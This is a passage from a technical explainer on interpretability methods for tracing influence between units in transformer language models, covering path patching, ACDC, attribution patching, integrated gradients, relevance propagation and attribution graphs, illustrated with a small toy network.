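Newer work has mostly avoided the full neuron-by-neuron experiment, either by perturbing larger units or by replacing the perturbation with a calculation. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) works with whole layers. It removes one layer at a time, reruns the model, and measures how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changes. This gives a complete forward map, with one row and one column per layer, from only a few dozen perturbations. One variant removes the layer only while the model processes the prompt. Any change in later layers while the model generates the answer must then come from the loss of information that the removed layer would have left at earlier positions.

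*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts in language models, works with individual learned features. It defines the influence of feature u on feature v as v's value in a normal run minus v's value when u is absent. A forward ablation would measure this difference directly, but *SCAN* estimates it from gradients because that is more efficient.

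## How to separate direct connections from indirect ones

A forward map records total effects, so it doesn't separate direct connections from indirect ones. In the three-unit network, raising A from 0.2 to 1.0 raises C by 0.2, which looks like a weak excitatory link. In fact, A has a strong positive connection to C and an almost equally strong negative route through B.

Total effects alone can't distinguish some wiring diagrams. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which A affects C only through B, and another in which A affects C directly while B also takes input from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching of A can give the same result for both. Telling them apart requires either the model's weights or an experiment that lets the change travel along only one route.

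### The direct connection between two neurons

Take two MLP neurons at the same token position, with u in an earlier layer than v. If u's activation changes by Δn_u and nothing else that writes to the residual stream reacts, the stream at v's layer changes by exactly Δn_u × w_out,u. Normalization then divides the stream by a scale s. If s stays fixed, the input to v's nonlinearity changes by

Δz_v = Δn_u × (w_out,u · w_in,v) / s

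LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scale are linear, so the researcher can fold them into w_in,v beforehand. If u's activation rises by 2, the dot product is 0.6 and s is 4, then v's input rises by 0.3. The effect on v's activation depends on how close v was to its threshold.

Computing these dot products requires no perturbed runs. For GPT-2 small, multiplying the weight matrices for its 66 pairs of layers gives all 620 million dot products, which fit in about 2.5 gigabytes. The prompt matters only through s and the size of the change in u. A large dot product shows that u can change v, but not that the model uses this connection.

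A gated neuron has two inputs, so each source has two direct connections to it. Its activation is g(a) × b, where a is the gate's input and b is the plain dot product. The formula above gives a change for each, using the gate's weights for Δa and the other set for Δb, and the activation changes by

g(a + Δa) × (b + Δb) − g(a) × b

When the gate value g(a) is close to zero, even a large change in b has little effect on the activation. When b is negative, increasing g(a) makes the activation more negative, so a positive dot product with the gate's weights does not always mean excitation. Changes in g(a) and b also interact. Suppose a source raises g(a) from 1 to 2 and b from 3 to 4, so the activation rises from 3 to 8. Of that increase of 5, the change in g(a) alone would have added 3 and the change in b alone would have added 1, while the remaining 1 appears only when both change.

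Because MLPs and normalization work on one position at a time, only attention heads can carry influence between positions. For a single head with matrix W and attention weight α, the effect is

Δz_v = Δn_u × α × (W w_out,u) · w_in,v / (s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the normalization scales at the head and at v. This assumes that α doesn't change, but u can change it. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the position doing the reading, with a key vector at each position it could read from. By altering the key at its own position, u can make the head read more or less from there. If attention heads count as units, then every influence between positions is indirect.

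### Path patching step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their sources were attention heads, but the procedure for neurons is the same:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and a contrasting one, and store every activation from both. In a pair from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Robert gives someone a ring in one prompt and Matthew does in the other, with the rest of the text unchanged.
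2. Run the original prompt again, with the source set to its value from the contrasting prompt.
3. During that run, overwrite every unit between the source and the target with its stored original value, so that none of them can react.
4. Record the input that reaches the target. Its difference from the original input is the direct effect.
5. To see whether this link matters to the model's answer, run the original prompt once more with the target's input set to the recorded value, and let everything after the target respond.

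The first four steps measure one unit's influence on another. The fifth measures influence on the output through that connection, which is what Wang and colleagues report. One frozen run gives a whole column of direct effects, because the code can record each later unit's input just before overwriting its output.

In the small network, there is only one intermediate unit to hold:

| Route that carries the change | A as C receives it | B | C | Change in C |
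|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | |
| Direct only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Through B only | 0.2 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the answer and found only a few, all in the last layers. They then looked for heads that affected the queries of those heads, and continued until they had a circuit of 26 heads. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) applied the same method, path patching, to MLP layers. The MLP in layer 10 affects the output both directly and through the MLP in layer 11, and path patching let them change the direct route without disturbing the indirect one.

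Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but recomputed the MLPs and the normalization, so a route from one head to another through an MLP counts as direct in their results. For two neurons at the same position, the options are:

| Held at original values | What counts as direct |
|---|---|
| Heads, other neurons and normalization scales | The weight product only |
| Heads and other neurons | The weight product and any effect on the scale |
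| Heads only | All of the above, plus routes through other MLP neurons |

Path patching can also isolate longer chains. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) does this by copying parts of the network until each path has its own copy of the input. Researchers can then feed the contrasting prompt to any chosen set of paths and the original prompt to the rest. A network with two layers and skip connections has four paths, because a signal can pass through or around each layer. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so it has 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) paths at a single position, even if each layer counts as one unit. Researchers therefore test paths they already suspect are important.

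Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a two-layer model learns to repeat a sequence it has seen earlier. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one earlier. The paths in this account explained only 28% of the second-layer heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths that the account left out raised the figure to 73.5%.

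### When the routes do not add up

The direct effect of 1.2 and the effect through B of −1.0 add up to the total because C is a weighted sum of A and B. Suppose instead that C cannot go below zero:

C = max(0, 1.5A − B)

The direct effect is still 1.2 and the total is still 0.2, but changing only B now takes C from 0.3 to 0, an effect of −0.3. The effects of the two routes add up to 0.9. Subtracting that from the total leaves −0.7, which is an interaction between the routes and belongs to neither alone.

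Researchers often measure the direct effect and subtract it from the total to get the indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this for effects on the output. In the example, subtraction gives an indirect effect of −1.0 instead of −0.3, because it assigns the whole interaction to the indirect route.

Interactions in real models can be as large as the effects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured them for GPT-2 small's attention heads, again on the sentences about names and with the output as the target. For one head, copying its activation from the original prompt into a prompt with unrelated names raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58 logits. Copying the head's activation from the unrelated prompt into the original lowered that preference by only 0.29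 logits. The difference is the interaction between this head and everything that bypasses it.

The interaction is provably zero if the rest of the network is linear over the range of the change. Otherwise, its size is at most the change in the head's output, times the change in what bypasses the head, times the greatest curvature of the network in between. Similar prompts should therefore produce smaller interactions, and they did. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). With unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The interaction was effectively zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so a method that works on compiled models may still fail on trained ones.

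### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

Path patching tests one suspected link at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It treats the model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one unit to the input of a later one. Starting from the full graph, it visits the units in order from the output back to the input. At each unit, it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, by replacing what the edge carries with its value from a contrasting prompt. Edges removed earlier stay removed. If D is the divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, the algorithm deletes the edge for good when

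D after removal − D before removal < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

The best-known result came from prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the sentences about names, ACDC kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With a threshold about 14 times lower, it found those heads along with others that the earlier work had not documented.

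The number of edges ACDC keeps depends heavily on the threshold. In a small model with 1,377 edges, tested on completing Python documentation, it kept 258 edges at a threshold of 0.005 and 34 at 0.095. Conmy and colleagues also found that the order in which they tested the edges affected the results on one task.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can matter. In the version of the small network without a floor at zero, suppose the divergence is the change in C and the threshold is 1.1. If ACDC tests the edge from B first, removing it moves C by 1.0, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing the edge from A then brings C back to 0.2 from its original value, so ACDC deletes that edge too. The circuit is now empty because the two strong connections nearly cancel. If ACDC tests the edge from A first, removing it moves C by 1.2, so ACDC keeps it and deletes only the edge from B. With a threshold below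 1.0, ACDC keeps every edge in either order.

Redundancy can also hide connections. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical units. Any majority of the units fully accounts for the result, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit will leave out units that are just as active as the ones it keeps. An edge missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore still carry influence.

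Testing each edge takes at least one run of the model. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, the search on the sentences about names took eight minutes with each head treated as a single unit, and larger searches sometimes took several hours. Testing the 620 million neuron pairs at one position in GPT-2 small would take about 72 days at 100 runs a second. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to individual neurons only in a tiny transformer compiled from a program. Edge attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects from gradients.

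ACDC also scores each edge by its effect on the model's output, so it deletes a strong link between two neurons if the second one doesn't affect the prediction. To use it for an influence map, a researcher would have to end the graph at the target neuron and measure the change in that neuron's input instead.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, propose a faster forward method that can target any internal unit. They split the source's activation into a part of interest, usually its deviation from the mean, and a remainder. Fixed rules then carry the two parts separately through each later layer, and the part of interest that arrives at the target is the source's contribution. They report that this finds circuits in seconds rather than hours. The two parts always add up to the real activation, but nonlinear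 steps can mix them, and the rules have to assign the mixture to one of them. In attention, for example, everything that depends on both parts goes to the remainder. The measured contribution therefore depends on the rules chosen, and may differ from what an intervention would measure.

### Recovering direct links from total effects

In a linear network, a complete forward map contains enough information to work out the wiring. The small network is linear as long as A stays above 0.5. A small increase in A then raises B by twice as much and lowers C by half as much. A small increase in B alone lowers C by the same amount. The total slopes are therefore 2 from A to B, −1 from B to C and −0.5 from A to C. The route through B accounts for (−1) × 2, so the direct slope from A to C is

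−0.5 − (−1)(2) = 1.5

which is the weight in the network's definition.

The same calculation works for any number of units. Put the total slopes in a matrix T, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and the direct slopes in a matrix D of the same shape. A total effect is the sum of the effects along chains of every length, so

T = D + D² + D³ + …

The series ends because a transformer has no loops. Solving for the direct slopes gives

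D = I − (I + T)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. One perturbed run per source is enough to fill in T. Since the weights already give the direct links between neurons at one position, the recovered values are useful there mainly as a check. If they disagree with the weight products, either the effects were not linear or something was left out.

Nonlinearity makes the calculation inaccurate because the effects no longer add. In the version where C cannot go below zero, subtracting B's separate effect from the total gives 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, but path patching gives a direct effect of 1.2. Mixing perturbations of different sizes can also give the wrong answer, even in the original network. At A = 0.2, a tiny perturbation of A has no effect on B, while patching A to 1.0 gives an average total slope of 0.25 for C. Combining the two gives a direct slope of 0.25 instead of 1.5.

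Unmeasured units also distort the estimates. If the researcher never records B, they can't subtract the effect that passes through it, and the direct slope from A to C is estimated as −0.5, which has the wrong sign. A map that covers only MLP neurons has this problem throughout, because it counts every route through attention heads as a direct link between neurons.

The calculation also amplifies measurement noise. If each of the three total slopes has an independent error of 0.1, the direct slope has an error of about 0.24, because the errors in the slopes to and from B enter through their product. With thousands of intermediates, there are thousands of such products. This is a small concern for single perturbations in 32-bit precision, but it may be a larger one for estimates made by adding noise to many sources at once.

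### What holding units fixed assumes

The direct effect of 1.2 is measured with A at 1.0 and B at 0. The network never enters this state by itself, because B is always 1 when A is 1.0. C reaches 1.5 in this state, but normally never exceeds 0.75, whatever the value of A. If a later unit switched on when C passed 1, path patching would show A activating that unit directly, even though no input would ever make this happen. So although the weight of 1.5 is real, path patching may show downstream effects that never occur when the network runs normally.

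Using similar prompts makes the mixed state less extreme, but it can also hide the effects of some heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in each sentence instead of using unrelated ones, the interactions nearly disappeared. The effects of four heads that help detect the repeated name also nearly disappeared, because both versions of the sentence contained a repeated name. With unrelated names, one of these heads had ranked second among all 144.

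Freezing attention patterns removes routes that the model uses. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, one group of heads works mainly by steering later heads' attention away from certain positions. Replacing this group's output with its output from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles changed the model's preference for the right name from 3.55 logits to −3.16, because the later heads switched their attention and copied the wrong name. Freezing the later heads' attention patterns would block this route and make the first group look unimportant.

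Freezing the normalization scale usually removes much less. Suppose the residual stream has length 50 and a neuron writes a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The stream becomes 0.5% longer, so normalization shrinks everything already in it by about 0.5%. A target that was receiving an input of 4 from the stream loses 0.02, even if its input weights have zero dot product with the neuron's vector. One such change is negligible, but it reaches every later unit at that position. It also grows with the square of the vector's length while the vector is short compared with the stream. This effect can be measured separately by running the same perturbation with the scale frozen and again with it recomputed, then taking the difference. The same comparison works for attention patterns.

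## How to trace influence backward with gradients and relevance rules

Forward mapping and path patching need at least one run per source, whereas one backward pass estimates every source's influence on a single target. Each estimate is a prediction of an intervention's effect.

### Attribution patching

Suppose a source has the activation a₀ on the original prompt and a₁ on a contrasting one. Write T(a) for the value of the target when the researcher sets the source to a and lets everything after it respond. Activation patching measures T(a₁) − T(a₀), the total effect. A Taylor expansion writes the same quantity as

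T(a₁) − T(a₀) = (a₁ − a₀) T′(a₀) + ½ (a₁ − a₀)² T″(a₀) + …

where T′ is the slope of the target with respect to the source and T″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = (a₁ − a₀) × T′(a₀)

If the source is a list of numbers, such as a head's output, we multiply each difference by its own slope and add the products.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), shows that three runs are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch on one target:

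1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every activation.
3. Run backward from the target on the original prompt and store the gradient for every earlier activation.

Each source then needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, so Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold saving. By the same arithmetic, the saving for the model's 307,200 MLP neurons is more than seven-million-fold.

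The target can be a neuron instead of an output logit. To find what drives neuron v, the researcher starts the backward pass at z_v, the input to v's nonlinearity. This gives one row of the influence matrix, which contains the estimated total effect on z_v of every earlier unit at v's position and at the positions before it. A gated neuron has two inputs and needs a backward pass for each.

The same code can estimate direct effects. Automatic differentiation software has a "stop-gradient" operation that treats a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. Applying it to the outputs of all units between source and target serves the same purpose as freezing them in path patching.

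In the small network, the slope of C with respect to A is 1.5 at A = 0.2. If A is raised to 1.0, attribution patching predicts that C will rise by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, but C actually rises by 0.2. Because B is off at A = 0.2, the gradient includes only the direct route from A to C, so the prediction equals the direct effect.

Attribution patching is exact for B's input, which rises by 1.6, but it predicts no change in B's output, which really rises by 1.

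Nanda found that the approximation was decent for small pieces of a model, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. (AtP*, GIM and methods that use second derivatives aim to correct some of its errors.)

Without a contrasting prompt, the researcher can use zero as the comparison value. The score is then the activation times the gradient, which estimates how much the target would fall if the source were set to zero. On the original prompt, A scores 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is correct. On the contrasting prompt, A scores 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5, but the correct score is +0.5, because setting A to zero would lower C from 0.5 to 0.

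### Scoring connections instead of units

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to a single connection. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the score of the edge from u to v as the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient of the model's performance with respect to v's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP needs a small constant number of forward and backward passes, while ACDC needs one forward pass per edge.

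For two MLP neurons at the same position, with normalization frozen, the score is

Δn_u × (w_out,u · w_in,v) / s × ∂m/∂z_v

where m is the output being explained. The part before ∂m/∂z_v is the direct effect of u on v's input, and ∂m/∂z_v is how strongly the output depends on that input. A map of neuron-to-neuron influence needs only the first part. EAP multiplies the two, so like ACDC it can miss strong connections between neurons.

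The small network shows how this can break a pathway. With C as the output, the edge from A to C scores 1.2 and the edge from B to C scores 1 × (−1) = −1. The edge from A to B scores 1.6 × 0 = 0, because small changes in B's input don't affect C while B is off. EAP would therefore keep the edge from B to C and drop the one from A to B, even though it has the largest weight in the network.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

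Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score a network's inputs, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope over the whole change:

effect = (a₁ − a₀) × average of T′(a) for a between a₀ and a₁

This is exact for a single source. In the small network, 0.3 of A's 0.8 change lies below the threshold, where the slope of C is 1.5, and the other 0.5 lies above it, where the slope is −0.5. The result is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.2, which is the true effect.

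In practice, researchers compute the gradient at a few points and average them. The table uses evenly spaced points ending at A = 1.0.

| Slope taken from | Slope | Predicted change in C |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A = 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 points | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 10 points | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The whole path | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A function with one sharp bend is a hard case, but it shows that the number of points can change even the sign.

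Using this method on a single internal unit would be pointless, because an ordinary patch gives the exact answer in one run. It saves time only when many units move together and share the same backward passes. The units can be moved in several ways, which give different scores.

One option is to move a layer's activations from their original values to their contrasting ones while leaving the prompt unchanged. *MIB* notes that this must be repeated for each layer, so using ten points per layer in a 12-layer model takes 120 backward passes.

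EAP-IG moves the input embeddings instead, which covers all the layers at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) to deal with gradients that are zero at the original prompt. The method averages the gradient at v's input over several blends of the two prompts, then multiplies the average by the change in u's output. They found five blends were enough in practice.

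Blending also lets researchers measure the output by its divergence from the model's normal predictions. This divergence has its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP would score every edge zero.

Conductance is an older way to measure how much of a change passes through a hidden neuron. It also moves the inputs from one prompt to the other, but multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's actual change in that step:

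conductance of y = sum over steps of (∂T/∂y at that step) × (change in y during that step)

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe this method as arguably the most principled extension of integrated gradients to internal units. They note that EAP-IG is nearly identical, except that it averages the gradient before multiplying by the neuron's total change. The two methods agree if the neuron changes at a steady rate.

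Suppose instead that y stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second half, while the target's slope with respect to y is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The slope is 0 while y rises, so the conductance is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 1 by the total change of 1 and gives a score of 1.

In the small network, B's conductance is −1.0 and the direct route carries 1.2, which add up to the true change of 0.2.

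### Rules that conserve credit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. *RelP* (2025), by Jafari and colleagues, applies these rules to attribution patching. Standard attribution patching multiplies the change in a source by a gradient from a backward pass. RelP replaces that gradient with a coefficient computed using the LRP rules and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

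Arora and colleagues developed much the same method independently. For Llama 3.1, they use four rules:

| Step in the model | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Normalization | Hold the scale constant |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function x × σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Product of two inputs in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |

The SiLU rule replaces the gradient at x with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at x. The curve reaches its minimum near x = −1.28, where the gradient is zero and an ordinary backward pass carries no attribution through it. The rule's coefficient there is about 0.22, so some attribution still passes through.

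Halving each factor's credit prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, 3 × 4 = 12. Each factor's gradient is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, a total of 24. Halving gives each factor 6, which adds up to the actual activation. Without this rule, credit would double every time a path passed through a gated MLP.

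Arora and colleagues prove that, with these rules, the credit assigned to a step's inputs adds up to its output. The proof assumes the steps have no constant terms, but B in the small network has one. At A = 1.0, A's credit for C is 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5, although C is 0.5. The missing 1.0 comes from the constant −1 in B's input. For a unit like B, the rules also give a coefficient equal to the gradient, so RelP still predicts a change of 1.2 when A rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

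The half rule conserves credit, which is useful for dividing up an activation the model has already computed, but it understates the response to a small change in either factor. In the earlier example, the gated neuron's activation rises by 5, from 3 to 8. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 4, and the halved gradient predicts 2.

RelP scores, like ordinary gradients, depend on the prompt used to compute them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the coefficients on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to copying clean activations into the corrupted run. Its scores therefore predict the results of a different experiment than scores computed on the clean prompt do.

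### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to build a version of the model in which the connections between units are linear, so the gradient gives their effects exactly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

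For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with these features and froze the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on that prompt. They also added the transcoder's reconstruction error back as a constant. The resulting "local replacement model" has the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

The direct link from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

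link = (activation of s) × w

where w adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The links into a feature account for the input to its nonlinearity. One backward pass per target, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization scales, gives all of its incoming links. Ameisen and colleagues say the same procedure works with ordinary MLP neurons in place of learned features.

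One of their examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's initial, and the paths meet at features that promote the whole acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the method can't show.

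Other prompts show more clearly what freezing attention leaves out. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simple models, the reason is that the word followed an earlier "Aunt". By default, the graph also omits features that other features have switched off, because it includes only active ones.

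To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and scale each feature's incoming links so they add up to 1. They then add the strengths of all paths between two features, with a series like the one that relates direct slopes to total slopes. Because the absolute values remove the signs, opposing paths can't cancel. In the small network at A = 1.0, the weights into C are 1.5 from A and −1 from B, or 60% and 40% by size. If we ignore the constant in B's input, all of B's share leads back to A, so A gets 100% of the influence on C. This percentage doesn't show that raising A would lower C.

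Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature inside the model and recording the change in later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This is rare evidence about influence between internal units, but part of the agreement comes from the design. Freezing attention nearly guarantees that the experiment will confirm direct links, so the test is informative mainly about effects that pass through other features.

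They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. This is a particular concern when mapping connections, because a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations through a different computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. If the original model does relay the signal through all those layers, the simpler graph leaves out real connections.

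*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares learned features with neurons on a task whose mechanism was largely known. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

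The most influential feature for the answer "18" responded strongly to later years in ordinary text, which made it look similar. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, this feature promoted large numbers regardless of it, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Together, these features may still add up to the right comparison, but they split it up differently from the neurons.

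### Tracing circuits in ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that learned features may be unnecessary for this kind of tracing. Most earlier comparisons represented an MLP by the coordinates of its output vector, which produced large circuits. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the model multiplies them by the output weights.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In a pair of prompts, one might begin "The parents" and should lead to "are", while the other begins "The parent" and should lead to "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, they chose units using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on another 40 pairs.

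The pipeline is simple:

1. Score each unit by the change in its activation between the two prompts, times its slope from integrated gradients or RelP. The target is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.
2. Average the scores over the training pairs and keep the k highest-scoring units.
3. Set all other units of the same type to their mean activations and measure the logit difference again.
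4. Reverse the test by ablating only the selected units.

Both results are on a scale where 0 is the logit difference with every unit ablated and 1 is the logit difference in the intact model. A good circuit scores near 1 when all units outside it are ablated, and near 0 when only the circuit is ablated.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which were eight times as numerous as the dimensions of the vectors they decomposed. RelP closed most of that gap and needed one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both tests in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons at every position. Arora and colleagues conclude that a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough to control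 the behaviour.

These numbers describe only the MLP part of the computation, because the attention heads kept running. They also come from pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number, so neurons that activate equally on both prompts score zero and are left at their averages. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without contrasting prompts, comparing activations with zero instead. Neuron activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other neuron-based choices, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also supported their conclusions.

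Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on several measures, including how easily people could interpret them. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by activation instead of tracing which ones affected the output. The objection seems fair, but their own tests measure how few units are needed, not how easy the units are to understand, so the two results don't directly conflict.

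#### Links between neurons

To find connections, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible links per example. They used a target neuron's activation in place of the output and scored each source as

link score = source activation × slope of target activation with respect to source activation

Without a contrasting prompt, this estimates how much of the target's current activation depends on the source. It was calculated in three ways. The first used integrated gradients with ten steps. The second used RelP, which gives a total effect that includes routes through other neurons. The third also stopped the gradient at all MLP layers between the source and target, which gives a direct effect. This definition still counts routes through frozen attention heads as direct.

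They then multiplied each link's share of the target's activation by the target's score for the output. If a source contributes 0.5 to a target activation of 2, its share is 0.25. If the target contributes 3 logits to the output, the link's score is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 logits. The final ranking therefore depends on the target's effect on the output as well as the source's effect on the target.

To test the rankings, the researchers kept the strongest links and removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming links or all its outgoing links. They then set the removed neurons to their mean values and measured the logit difference. Direct RelP links worked best, with about 100,000 of them recovering over 80% of the difference.

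This is evidence that the links identify neurons that matter to the output. It doesn't confirm the individual links, because the researchers didn't change a source neuron and check whether its target changed by the predicted amount. This test wouldn't detect a wrong link between two important neurons.

#### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined value of the top five logits. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to pick 23 of these neurons and sort them into six groups, including neurons for Texas and neurons that promote capitals.

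They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 and checked how the model's answer changed. For five of the six groups, the change fitted the group's description. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The sixth group, for the concept of a state, had no effect on the top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These are real interventions, but as in the agreement experiments, they measure only effects on the output.

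### Dividing credit without gradients

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces Unpack, which runs the model forward once and then divides credit backward using the stored activations and weights, without gradients or interventions. It treats attention heads and MLPs as lookups that select values and add them to the residual stream. A head selects values from other positions using its attention weights, and an MLP selects its neurons' output vectors using their activations.

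To trace an output token, Unpack first measures how much each head, MLP and input embedding contributes directly to that token's logit. It then works backward through each component:

1. For an MLP, divide its credit among its neurons according to how much each contributes in the relevant direction. Divide each neuron's credit among the earlier components according to what they added to the neuron's input.
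2. For an attention head, divide its credit among the positions it read from. Then divide it among the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values.
3. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

Unlike attribution graphs with frozen attention, this method gives credit to components that influence where a head attends. But it splits the credit equally among queries, keys and values by convention, without measuring how much each one mattered.

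Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions produces inflated shares when the contributions nearly cancel. In the small network at A = 1.0, C receives 1.5 directly from A and −1 from B, for a total of 0.5. Dividing by the total gives shares of 300% and −200%, and such inflated shares multiply over many steps. Unpack limits them by requiring the divisor to be at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here that is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, so the shares become 75% and −50%. They no longer add up to 100%, so some credit is lost.

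Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on GPT-2 small with 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John. They started the recursion from heads inside the known circuit, so the targets were internal. For each of three established connections, they checked whether the expected earlier heads ranked highly among the contributors to the later head's queries, keys or values, whichever earlier research had identified. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of cases, with median ranks between 1 and 3.

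These rankings left out the heads in the model's first layer and depended on knowing in advance which of the three inputs to examine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without this knowledge, MLPs and early heads can get large scores just because so many paths pass through them. They compared six versions of the method on the same task and chose one of the best for the other experiments. The versions that traced only keys did much worse.

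A separate experiment checked the one-step scores against interventions in five Pythia models. The researchers removed one component's contribution from the inputs of all later MLPs, or of all later attention layers, and measured the increase in perplexity. Among components of the same layer, the average rank correlation between the score and this increase was 0.86 to 0.96 for later MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for later attention layers. This supports the one-step score as a measure of a component's overall importance to later layers, but the experiment didn't test the full backward recursion or any single connection.

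### What a backward score predicts

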